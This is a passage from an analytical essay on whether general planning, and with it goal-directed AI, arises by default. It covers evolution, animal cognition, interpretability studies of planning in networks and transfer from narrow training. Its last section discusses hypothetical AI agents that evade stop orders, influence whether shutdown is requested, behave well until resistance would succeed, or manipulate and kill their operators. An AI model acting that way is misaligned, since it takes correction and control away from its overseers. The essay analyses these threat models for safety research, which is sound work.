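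The first lineage to succeed may also prevent others from following. Humans have caused mass extinctions and taken over the niche of dominant tool-user, as Shulman and Bostrom note, so a lineage that might have developed technology in another fifty million years may now never do so. Suppose each of the twenty had used up only a tenth of its opportunities when humans appeared. Under Common, each would have had a 5% chance of succeeding by then, and twenty failures would be unsurprising.

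| What the twenty failures are worth | Odds on self-sampling | Odds on self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty independent trials | 1,000,000 to 1 for Rare | 2,000 to 1 for Rare |
| Four independent trials | 16 to 1 for Rare | 31 to 1 for Common |
| Twenty trials, each a tenth complete | 3 to 1 for Rare | 180 to 1 for Common |

The explanation that humans developed general planning first and forestalled other animals is weaker for dolphins than for some other species. Dolphins' ancestors had large brains many millions of years before hominins did, so they had plenty of time to develop it.

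They may never have been suitable, though. A dolphin can't hold a tool well or light a fire underwater. Most octopuses live alone and die young after breeding once, so they have little chance to teach their offspring. We don't know which of these things matter. A defender of Common can keep excluding lineages that lacked hands, long childhoods or language until only humans are left, but the hypothesis can then no longer be tested.

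### Crows, dolphins and octopuses

Animals outside our ancestry can provide evidence free of the selection effect, because we would exist whether or not they were intelligent. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation. If it exists on either 1% or 100% of planets like ours, finding it here is a hundred times more likely if the higher figure is correct. The same reasoning applies to intelligence that evolved separately from ours.

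The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless use tools, solve problems and sometimes play. Their nervous system is also very different from ours. About two thirds of its neurons lie outside the brain, according to *The Cosmic Zoo*. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* treats cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses and cuttlefish, as an independent origin of intelligence in animals with little social life. Cuttlefish can remember the circumstances in which they learned what a signal meant. *Time in mind* notes that they do this without a hippocampus, a part of the brain that vertebrates use for such memories.

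The crows and ravens that did well in the planning experiments also evolved their abilities separately from ours. Dolphins are more closely related to us, but *Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition* describes how their neocortex, the outer layer of a mammal's brain, expanded very differently from that of primates. Von Economo neurons, a type of brain cell that researchers have linked to complex social behaviour, also evolved separately in primates, whales, elephants and raccoons, according to *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*.

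This is good evidence that flexible problem-solving evolves fairly readily once animals have nervous systems. It would be hard to explain if ape intelligence were a freak accident. But all these animals could still have inherited features that evolved by luck. For example, eyes have evolved many times, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which the common ancestor already had. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that some obscure feature of the common ancestor of octopuses and humans might likewise have been essential to later intelligence and very unlikely to evolve.

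A more serious limit is that all of these lineages stopped well short of general planning. Crow intelligence might be a kind that further selection can't raise to the human level, just as making a chess program better at chess wouldn't turn it into a scientist. The clever animals are therefore evidence that intelligence evolves easily, but also evidence against the idea that it normally becomes general.

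### The dispute over hard steps

The dates of major events in evolution may show whether our ancestors were extraordinarily lucky. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's life. He saw no reason for the time evolution needs to be related to a star's lifetime, so it would be a coincidence if intelligence usually took about that long to evolve. If it usually evolved much faster, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer, so most planets never produce it and the few that do tend to produce it late.

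He explained this by "hard steps", which *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines as steps that are unlikely to happen in the time available. The chance of completing n hard steps within a time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. Scientists now expect Earth to stay habitable for only another billion years or so, so humans appeared about four fifths of the way through its habitable period. Among planets that complete n hard steps before becoming uninhabitable, the share that finish at least this early is about 0.8ⁿ, which is 21% for seven steps and 1% for twenty.

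Hanson compares the steps to locks that a person must pick by trial and error within an hour. One lock takes ten hours on average and another takes a hundred. Most people fail, but those who succeed spend about the same time on each, because anyone who takes long on either lock runs out of time. The dates in the record can therefore suggest how many steps were hard, but not how hard each one was.

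Carter originally thought the change from ape to human was a hard step. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one hard step has happened since our lineage split from the chimpanzees'. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) goes further and argues that the time from *Australopithecus*, an early hominin, to *Homo sapiens* was too short to be a plausible hard step. A rough calculation supports him. If the step became possible only at the split, with about 1.1 billion years left, its date would be spread almost evenly over that period on planets where it happened in time. The chance of it falling within the first six million years would be about 0.5%. This calculation doesn't apply if many clever animals could have taken the step over hundreds of millions of years.

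Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, doubt that there were any hard steps. They point out that Earth's surface changed greatly, largely because of living things. People need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere did not reliably reach that until about 400 million years ago. Humans could therefore have lived on Earth only during the last 9% of its history. This would explain why we arrived so late, with no need for extraordinary luck.

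Mills and colleagues also argue that an event can look unique without being improbable. Its first occurrence may have prevented others, or time may have erased the evidence of them. The ancestors of plants gained their photosynthetic organelles from bacteria over a billion years ago, and for a long time this looked unique. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* gained its own in a very similar way about 100 million years ago. Biologists know of only three such species, and if they had died out in the distant past, we would probably not know of them. Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence, too, may have evolved more than once among the hominins, and that modern humans may then have driven out the others. They don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model.

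Neither side of this dispute does much to support Yudkowsky's use of the word "default". Carter calls a step hard only if it would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. A step that takes fifty million years on average would be easy by that standard, yet most lineages that faced demanding tasks for five million years would not complete it. Oxygen levels may explain why there were no people a billion years ago, but not why only one lineage has built spacecraft in the last 400 million years.

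### How much pressure is enough?

Defenders of the argument can reply that general planners are rare because nature seldom applies enough pressure, and that their rarity doesn't show what happens when the pressure is strong enough. Several things limit selection for intelligence. Brain tissue uses more than 20 times as much energy as the same amount of muscle, according to a letter in Inference (2021), so most animals have the smallest brains they can manage with. Shulman and Bostrom add that cleverer animals often mature more slowly, and that learning is of little use to an animal that will probably be eaten soon. Much of selection also acts on other traits, such as resistance to parasites.

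Population genetics suggests that weak selection pressure may produce nothing. Yudkowsky uses two standard approximations. If a new mutation gives its carriers an advantage s in a population of N, its chance of spreading to everyone is about 2s, and spreading takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has about a 6% chance of spreading and needs about 875 generations. If the extra brain tissue uses so much energy that the advantage falls to 0.3%, the chance is about 0.6% and the time is about 8,750 generations. An ability that depends on a long series of such mutations could then fail to evolve, even though each one helps.

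*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* argues that hominins probably faced much stronger selection on their brains than other animals, because cleverness is more likely to decide a contest between two people than one between two scorpions. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (2021) argues that stronger selection within a niche makes lineages with different starting points converge on the same result. Developers can also apply selection pressure deliberately, as Christiano emphasises, and can set gradually harder problems.

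This reply is reasonable, and it accounts for the spiders and probably the octopuses. But using it requires a way to measure the pressure on a lineage without looking at what the lineage became. Otherwise, one could say that any animal that didn't become a general planner had too little pressure, and no evidence could count against the claim. It also requires other lineages that were under about as much pressure as hominins, and a way to place AI training on the same scale.

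The kind of pressure matters as well as the amount. Cheetahs have presumably been under intense selection for speed, which made them fast. If hominins became general because selection rewarded them for solving many unfamiliar problems, then a theorem-prover under equally strong pressure to find proofs might become very good only at proofs. Yudkowsky and Soares admit in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that there is no mature theory of generality and that they can't quantify the range of challenges a mind can handle. Without such a measure, nobody can calculate how much pressure, on how wide a range of tasks, would be enough to produce generality. Nobody can rerun hominin evolution with half the pressure, but developers can train the same network many times on different tasks and count how often it generalises.

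## Does limited training make neural networks general planners?

A network could learn to plan without anyone building a planner into it, but only be able to plan within its own game. Evidence that planning arises in networks is therefore not yet evidence that it transfers to fields outside their training, which Yudkowsky's argument also requires.

### Looking for a plan inside a network

Lind's simulated animals reached their reward without predicting anything, so success at a task doesn't show that a network plans. But networks are easier to study than ravens, because researchers can record and change any number a network computes.

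Researchers usually start with a probe, a very simple formula that uses some of the network's internal numbers to predict what the network will do later. A similar probe might predict from a cat's brain activity that the cat was about to go to the stove. The brain would then contain information about where the cat was going, but that information might play no part in what the cat did. So researchers next alter the activity. If they replace the pattern for "stove" with the pattern for "fridge" and the cat walks to the fridge, the pattern helps to control the cat. They can also check whether the network's behaviour is consistent with planning, for instance whether it does better when it has more time to compute before it acts.

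### A network that learned to push boxes

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to finish many moves later. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by reinforcement over 250 million moves, on eight-by-eight boards with four boxes. The network had no built-in component for predicting what its moves would do, and no built-in procedure for searching through them.

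The researchers trained a probe to predict, from the network's activity, whether the player would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. The probe had only 160 adjustable numbers, and a similar probe that saw the board instead of the network's activity did far worse, so the probe was probably not solving the puzzle itself. Its predictions for the whole board looked like routes from boxes to targets. While the network computed, the routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and longer routes replaced some that proved impossible. When the researchers made the player wait for five moves before acting, the probe's predictions became more accurate.

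They then built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. The network normally takes the short path. The researchers added the pattern for "never step here" to the squares on the short path, and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. The player then took the long path and still solved the level in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on which of the network's three layers they had altered. Random patterns had this effect about 30% of the time. Making the network push a box along the long path worked less often, in 56% to 81% of attempts.

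*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes part of the mechanism in a network of this kind. Some of the network's connections encode how each move changes a position, which amounts to part of a model of the game. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a route and erase its last few steps, so another route can form.

This is planning in the sense used here, and it arose without a small genome, culture or rivals. That gives Premise 3 some support, because a hard task and a simple search were enough to produce a planner of some kind. But the network's design helped, since its memory has the same layout as the board and it goes through three rounds of computation before each move. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a more ordinary network, but they say nobody yet knows whether a generic agent can learn to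 plan in a generic environment. Their network still formed plans when they added boxes or made walls appear, but it was still playing Sokoban in those tests.

### Chess moves found and then dropped

Researchers had found something similar in chess. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) showed that Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess network, often uses information about later moves to choose its next one. That work examined only a single line of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and that it processes several lines.

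Leela is a weaker example of planning that nobody designed than the Sokoban network is, because Leela learns from a planner that people wrote. Its developers train it to match the choices of a program that searches through possible continuations.

Later work on Leela shows that a network can contain a planner without following it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would have chosen if its computation had stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had found the winning move but the final output was a different one. Nearly half of these puzzles led to checkmate. The look-ahead seemed to be working normally, but the winning line usually involved a sacrifice, and the last layers increasingly favoured safe moves. When the researchers pushed the network away from safe play, it solved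 71.7% of these puzzles. Papineau similarly describes people as planners whose older habits still produce most of what they do.

### Planning a rhyme

In 2025 Anthropic studied how its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes the second line of a rhyming couplet. The researchers had guessed that the model wrote word by word without much forethought. But after a first line ending in "grab it", they found activity representing "rabbit" before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed this activity, the line ended in "habit" instead, and the middle of the line changed to fit. In 25 other poems, they added activity for unrelated words, and 70% of the resulting lines ended in the word they had chosen.

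Pre-training rewards a model only for predicting the next word, but doing so sometimes requires knowing a later one. One of the researchers gives an example in the LessWrong post *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. A model asked what to call someone who studies the stars should begin its answer with "an" only because the word after it will be "astronomer".

Studies from 2026 disagree about how common this is. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and concluded that all of them plan in this way. They altered a model's activity at the end of the first line and checked how the second line changed. One model had originally written a second line that began "Soaring above" and ended in "sing". When the researchers pushed it towards words that rhyme with "light", the line began the same way but continued "bathed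 in a golden light". The new rhyme also changed the words leading up to it.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show why predicting a model's rhyme from its internal activity isn't enough to establish that the model uses a plan. In the largest model of each of three families, their probes could predict the coming rhyme from activity at the line break. When they replaced that activity with activity from a poem that had a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of attempts, but the other two models hardly changed. Those two models seem to keep using the last word of the first line while they write the second.

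*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard for planning, requiring that the planned word also cause the wording that leads up to it. A model with 14 billion parameters met this standard on a simple task, choosing "an" because "accountant" was coming, while models with under 2 billion always chose "a". In couplets, however, even the larger models seldom chose words to lead up to the rhyme, though they often had one in mind in advance.

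Part of the disagreement is about what to count as planning, but all these studies concern very short distances. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break. In ordinary prose, their probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than a guess based on how common each token is. Predicting text seems to produce a little forethought, but far less than a week-long project requires. Today's models can plan such work by writing out their reasoning before they act, and developers train them for this by using reinforcement learning to reward reasoning that leads to good results.

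### Practising only mathematics

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the language model Qwen3-14B-Base only on mathematics. One copy was rewarded for correct answers (reinforcement learning), and another learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model.

| Test (% right) | Before | After reinforcement learning on mathematics | After imitating solutions |
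|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Planning problems (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

The huge rise in the planning score may have had little to do with better planning, though it is what Yudkowsky would predict. The score rose slightly more in the copy that imitated solutions, which got worse at programming and at following instructions. The original model had also had no training in answering questions, so it may have failed many planning problems for other reasons, such as giving its answer in the wrong form. Huan and colleagues measure transfer by averaging relative gains, so a huge rise on one test can dominate the result. The planning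 test accounts for about 87% of the total gain after reinforcement learning on the four tests of reasoning outside mathematics. The improvements in programming and science are smaller but more convincing.

Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 publicly available models that other developers had trained to reason. Most of those that did well in mathematics did not carry their gains over to other fields.

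In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the reinforcement learning on two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B, using 48,000 mathematics problems of the same kind. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training made it better at programming, but not at every other task.

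To find out why, Cheng and colleagues compared how Qwen solved 240 questions before and after training, with 16 attempts at each. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the later attempts used a strategy that was absent from the earlier 16, but the model may already have had it, because a strategy used in 1% of attempts has an 85% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts. They therefore explain transfer largely as a change in which strategies the model prefers. On this account, the model improves in other fields where the strategies that work in mathematics also work, and gets worse in fields that need strategies the training has suppressed.

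Varied practice seems to transfer somewhat better. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of a small language model on 100 games, 100 mathematics problems or 100 programming problems, then tested them on 3,100 reasoning puzzles. The untrained model solved 56.0% of the puzzles, the programming copy 59.0%, the mathematics copy 62.3% and the games copy 63.5%. Changes on separate tests of mathematics and software engineering were inconclusive. In *Stratagem* (2026), training on several games produced better results than training on a single game in six of nine tests.

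Transfer can also fail almost completely. The model in *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* (2026) learned to play dialogue games, including the word-guessing game Wordle. Its score on unseen games from the same family tripled, from 13.4 to 41.2. On other games it scored 7.9 and finished fewer of them than the untrained model did. Transfer also depends on the type of reward. According to *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), training on ordinary chat with a learned grader improved performance in mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics did, but training with an automatic checker helped much less on open-ended tasks.

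Training on one subject can therefore improve performance in others, but nobody can yet reliably predict which ones. All of these experiments also use only text-based tasks, and all start with a model already trained on an enormous amount of text.

### Superhuman and still narrow

Some of the most impressive AI systems never became general. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself and beat the strongest programs in each. It plans because people designed it to. A network suggests promising moves, and a separate search procedure looks ahead through them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this search needs a perfect simulator of the rules. AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, learned its own model of each game, but DeepMind still had to train a separate network for each one.

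AlphaFold is further still from a general planner. It predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, a problem biologists had worked on for about fifty years. It doesn't choose actions, so it doesn't need to plan. This supports Ngo's view that some valuable science requires very few of the abilities needed to run a company.

However, these systems had no way to show any wider ability. AlphaZero receives only board positions and can respond only with moves, so its body of possible actions limits what it can show, as a dolphin's lack of hands does. A fairer test would train its network on a new task and check whether it learned faster than an untrained one. Yudkowsky never denied that narrow AI is possible. The main difficulty for his claim is that Go seemed extremely demanding until a specialised program mastered it. If "demanding" means only "too hard for a specialised solution",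 his claim is true by definition.

### General models in late 2026

The strongest AI systems of 2026 have much broader abilities. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

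General language models have also begun to control robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details, so its score depends on how well it applies a little practice to new situations.

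General language models have quickly become better at controlling robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks two of them first and second among robot controllers, ahead of every system designed to control robots. The robotics company XDOF tested OpenAI's Astra model on a real two-armed robot, using 16 tasks with 30 attempts at each. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) that Astra's average success rate rose from 19.6% to 41.2% between two versions released about two months apart. The newer version could also unfold a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

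These results depend partly on the equipment between the model and the motors. Anthropic found earlier in 2026 that models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pre-trained controller. In such cases, some of the skill comes from the controller.

People seem to have discovered Astra's talent for robotics largely after its release. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that OpenAI advertised the first version's skill at using computers and making 3D models. The following week, an employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and asked for a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. After five rounds, the painting was surprisingly good. This would be impressive transfer if OpenAI had not trained Astra on robots. But OpenAI has disclosed little about its training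 data since GPT-4 in 2023, so outsiders can't tell how much of it involved robots or simulated physics.

### What the models had already read

Astra's training would not be narrow even if it had never practised with a robot. Models like it learn from a large part of everything people have written, including repair manuals, physics textbooks and programs for controlling robots. Developers then train them to act over many steps, using software and responding to what happens. Such models may well be general planners, but they aren't evidence that limited training would have been enough.

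The same problem affects the studies of mathematics. Suppose a model gets better at planning journeys after practising only mathematics. Hard mathematics may have taught it to plan, or it may have already learned planning methods from human writing, with mathematics leading it to use them more often. Both explanations predict the same improvement. Cheng and colleagues' results fit the second better, but properly separating the two requires a model whose training history is known.

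Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small networks from scratch on invented arithmetic problems. The same calculation could appear in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. During pre-training, the networks saw problems of up to twenty steps in one setting but only two-step problems, in varying amounts, in the other. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally.

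Reinforcement learning failed to make the networks competent in the second setting when that setting made up none or only 0.1% of the pre-training, even though the underlying arithmetic was the same. At 1%, it succeeded, even on twenty-step problems. That small amount of earlier experience apparently let the networks produce enough correct answers for reinforcement learning to build on.

This is evidence against the idea that skill in one field carries over to another by itself. It also shows that the effect of a little earlier exposure could easily be mistaken for transfer from narrow training, since a model trained on most of the internet has had at least brief exposure to nearly every subject. But these networks had only 100 million parameters, and larger ones might need less exposure or none. Zhang and colleagues did find that networks pre-trained on problems of up to ten steps, which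 then practised on problems of 11 to 14, got better at problems of 15 to 20. But generalising to longer problems is easier than moving to a new field.

### Two forecasts from 2021

Events since 2021 have tested some of what Ngo and Yudkowsky said in their first conversation, though not very directly. Yudkowsky suspected that "Stack More Layers" alone would not lead to a GPT-6 that was a true artificial general intelligence, because he thought gradient descent on GPT-3 was not finding deep enough patterns of problem-solving.

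GPT-6 is far more capable than GPT-3, but developers did more than increase scale. They also added reinforcement learning on reasoning and on long tasks, which is close to what he thought was missing. So his forecast has not been refuted, and his reason looks good. But the forecast was also hard to refute, because people disagree about what counts as general intelligence, and no known public model of GPT-6's size has had only pre-training. He was probably too dismissive of pre-training. Reinforcement learning has worked so well partly because it starts from models that have already learned useful strategies from text.

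Ngo thought his theorem-prover, which might learn from problems set by another network, would have superhuman skill but no goals about the real world. He has largely been proved right about the skill, since AI now proves theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. His prediction about goals remains untested because, as far as is publicly known, the systems that proved these theorems are general language models or closely related to them, and any goals they have might come from the rest of their training.

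Developers seem to have reached this level of mathematical ability with general models, rather than with the "shallow mind" that Yudkowsky had conceded might prove a famous conjecture. That fits his belief that mathematical ability is closely connected with other abilities, but developers may simply find it cheaper to start from a model that can already read.

Ngo was reassured that language models could do some reasoning without first training on tasks in complex reinforcement-learning environments, and said he would have been less optimistic if they had needed that training. The outcome falls between these two cases. GPT-3 could reason a little without such training, but the best models of 2026 depend on a great deal of it. By his own standard, this should make him somewhat more worried than he was in 2021.

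### An experiment that would test narrow training

A proper test would start with networks that have random weights, so that they have learned nothing from human writing. All the tasks would need a common format, so that a network trained in one field could at least perceive and act in another. The GlyphBench collection already presents over 360 games as grids of symbols, with named actions. Researchers could add formal proofs, machine repair and bargaining with other players, and display every task's goal in the same way.

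They would then train several groups of networks, with the same size and the same number of attempts in each group.

| Group | Training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated proofs | The same thousand proof problems again and again | Shows what happens when a network can memorise its answers |
| New proofs | A different proof problem each time | Tests hard but narrow training |
| Many fields | New problems from ten fields, not including repair or bargaining | Tests varied training |
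| Specialists | New repair and bargaining problems | Shows how well a network of this size can do |
| Untrained | None | Shows how well a network does by chance |

The test would use repair and bargaining, which only the specialists had practised. Each network would first explore without any reward, for example by pulling a machine's levers and seeing what they move. It would then have one attempt at a goal. A network that works by habit would have no habits to use, since none of its actions there had ever been rewarded, but a planner could combine what it had just seen. Probes and interventions like those of Bush and colleagues could then show whether successful networks had planned. Researchers could also follow Zhang and colleagues and repeat the experiment with repair problems making up 0.1%, 1% and 10% of training.

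Because Yudkowsky's claim is about what happens by default, each group would need many networks with different random starting weights. If none of 20 networks trained on new proofs became a general planner, researchers could be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of such networks would. If 15 of the 20 did, it would be fair to say that this training produces general planners by default.

If the group trained on new proofs succeeded, Yudkowsky would have the direct evidence that human evolution can't supply. If only the group trained in many fields succeeded, general planning in AI would come from varied problems, as the evidence on foraging suggests it did in our ancestors. If both groups failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because the networks might be too weak. In 2021 Yudkowsky thought that an AI at the level of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics,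 would probably not destroy the world, and he was more concerned about one at Einstein's level. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the experiment with increasingly large networks, and agree beforehand how good at proofs a network must be before its failure to plan elsewhere counts against his view.

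## Does general planning bring goals of its own?

A network that passed this test could plan in a field it had never practised, but that alone would not make it hard to correct. The danger depends on premise 5, the claim that general planning brings outcome-directed behaviour that resists correction. This premise is difficult to assess because "having a goal" can mean several things.

### A locksmith's goals

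A locksmith can explain how to break into a house without wanting to go in. When a customer is locked out, he works until the door opens, and if one pick breaks he tries another. He also has a goal of his own, paying his mortgage, which is why he will answer the phone tomorrow and would fight anyone who tried to take away his licence.

A person can produce plans on request, persists in a task someone gives him, and has standing aims that last from one task to the next. The ability to produce plans gives him no reason to resist correction. Persistence might give him one while the task lasts, if he treats an order to stop as another obstacle. Standing aims are the most dangerous of the three in an AI, because they could give it a reason to resist correction at any time, and to behave well until resistance is likely to work.

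Most people have all three, so they can occur together, but this doesn't show that the ability to plan produces the standing aims. A rare disorder partly separates them. In 1984 the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and his colleagues described three patients with damage to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain. The patients had normal intelligence and could act when prompted, but they did almost nothing when left alone. This is close to planning on request without standing aims. But the patients had become intelligent while their drives still worked, and a person who never wanted anything might not have learned much.

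### Where human ambition comes from

In his first conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo argued that evolved emotions and reward signals drive people to pursue goals. Without these, he thought, we would be "much safer but not that much worse at pattern recognition". He argued that people want to take over the world mainly because it resembles things our ancestors evolved to do, such as taking over their tribe. Natural selection did very little to make brains good at science, so he expected an AI as good at science as Einstein to be much easier to build than one equally good at seizing power. If he is right, a mind trained only on science might understand a great deal without having many goals of its own.

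The programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, commenting on Ngo's summary, suggested that sex differences might be relevant evidence. He presumably meant that if men seek power more often than women without being more intelligent, then ambition must depend on something besides intelligence. Yudkowsky answered that men may seek power for "nonsmart reasons", but that sufficiently smart men and women follow the same reasoning. He thought a female version of himself would also try to save the world. He later gave the example of the mathematician John von Neumann, who was not a narrow specialist and also had opinions about politics.

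Von Neumann had the same evolved emotions as everyone else, so his example doesn't show what intelligence would do without human drives. One could equally cite Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture and then turned down a million-dollar prize, but he had those emotions too.

Yudkowsky's point about reasoning is better, but it gives an AI a reason to seek power only if the AI already has a large enough aim. Someone who wants to end malaria has a use for money, allies and influence over governments, while someone who wants to finish a crossword does not. Both may understand how useful power is in general, but whether it is worth the effort of getting depends on what they want.

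Ngo accepted that tribal politics is not the only source of human ambition. Yudkowsky replied that removing five causes of a disaster doesn't help much if two harder ones remain. That is a good reason for caution, but we can't learn from the human case whether the remaining causes would operate in an AI.

### Goals inside a proof

Yudkowsky also argued that mathematics involves goals, because people prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. But a mathematician who needs a result about prime numbers for a larger proof no longer needs it once that proof is finished. Subgoals like this are part of planning, and perhaps of persistence, but they aren't standing goals.

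Some subgoals do extend beyond mathematics. With more computers, an AI could try more proofs, so getting computers might be a useful subgoal. An AI that has seen only formal proofs has no model of a computer and no way to get one. A general language model that can run commands may have both. The objection is therefore stronger against the general models that now prove theorems than against the AI Ngo imagined.

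Yudkowsky's partial exception for theorem-proving allows for this difference, since he thought that a superhuman prover might turn out to be "not agentic".

### The planner for hypothetical problems

In their second conversation, Ngo asked about an AI that makes plans but doesn't try to carry them out. It receives a goal and a description of a real or imaginary situation, and returns a plan that would lead from that situation to the goal. Ngo argued that this AI reasons about consequences without choosing its own outputs to bring about a result in the real world.

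Yudkowsky agreed that the idea made sense and that such an AI would be somewhat less dangerous. He doubted that training would produce it, because an AI that practises on hypothetical problems need not care only about hypothetical problems. He also warned that a plan that would kill or corrupt its readers in an imaginary world might do the same to its readers in this one. Someone could also describe the real world to the AI as its next problem, which would turn it into the dangerous agent people had feared without changing anything inside it. Soares pointed out that this AI would still only describe plans, whereas a more frightening one would execute them. Yudkowsky answered that the difference was "one line of outer shell command", meaning a very short program that runs the AI and acts on its output.

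This shows that the AI could easily become dangerous, but not that it already has goals. Someone still has to give the planner a real situation, a goal and a way to act, and the danger is a good reason to guard against that.

People do give AIs all of these, of course. Companies sell AI agents that work on real tasks, check the results and try again. This adds persistence, but the goal still comes from the user and need not outlast the task. Whether the agent resists correction then depends partly on how it scores its plans. If it counts only whether a bridge gets finished, a plan that evades an order to stop will score higher than one that obeys. If it counts stopping on request as equally good, obeying scores well, but the agent may gain by influencing whether the request comes. (This is the problem that defeated the participants in Yudkowsky's workshop.)

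A plan can also be dangerous regardless of what produced it. Soares imagines a plan for a start-up company that would succeed almost every time anyone followed it. The plan would have to include ways to deal with whatever competitors did, perhaps including ways to find and exploit their psychological weaknesses. A person who followed it could do harm even if the AI that wrote it had never wanted anything.

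Ngo wondered whether developers could limit this danger by letting an AI produce only short outlines, and by training it to spend 99% of its thinking on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky thought 1% would be lethal in an AI that designed nanotechnology, because it would be enough for the AI to work out how to kill its operators. His example of a short outline was a program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!", which is perfectly safe but leaves out everything that makes saving the world difficult.

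Agatha Christie learned about poisons in a hospital dispensary and planned dozens of hypothetical murders for her novels, but as far as anyone knows she never killed anyone. Her skill would have served a real poisoner just as well, so Yudkowsky is right that the planning itself wasn't what made her safe, but it also didn't make her want to poison anyone.

### Old desires in new surroundings

People now plan in fields that early humans knew nothing about, but their basic desires have changed much less. Physicists still care about food, friends, their children and getting credit for their work.

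The writer Kaj Sotala sees this as a hopeful sign for AI. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, he gives the example of breeding moths for a light colour, in which the share of the gene variant for lightness rises from 60% to 67.5% in one generation. He says he would be breeding the moths for lightness rather than fitness, and that the variant's higher fitness measures how strongly he favours lightness. In the same way, he argues, natural selection gave people separate desires to have sex, to have children and to look after them, and most people still have all three.

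Many writers cite contraception as evidence that people have escaped the aims evolution shaped them to pursue. Sotala replies that people limited their families long before modern contraceptives. Foragers have to carry small children from camp to camp, and some practised infanticide. In one study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Farmers, whose children can soon work, tend to have larger families. So selection seems to have produced people who weigh children against other things, as they still do. In a 2022 study, 78% of people had children or wanted them. Sotala concludes that an AI trained to care about human values might keep caring about them as its abilities grow, just as people have kept caring about their children.

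One reader objected that wild moths, unlike the breeder's, change colour because colour affects whether they survive, so survival and reproduction are closer than colour to being the target. The reader also pointed out that a desire can stay the same while its results change completely. Sotala accepts this but rejects the stronger claim that human behaviour has become almost unrecognisable.

The same reader thinks the weaker claim is worrying enough, because some desires don't specify any particular action. Fear of death and concern for other people are ancient, but for most of history nobody could eradicate a disease. Once people understood infection, those desires led them to wipe out smallpox, which was unlike anything our ancestors had done. Similarly, our ancestors' taste for sweet food helped them find energy. Chemists have since worked hard to supply the sweetness without the energy,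 and people enjoy diet cola even though they know it gives them almost none.

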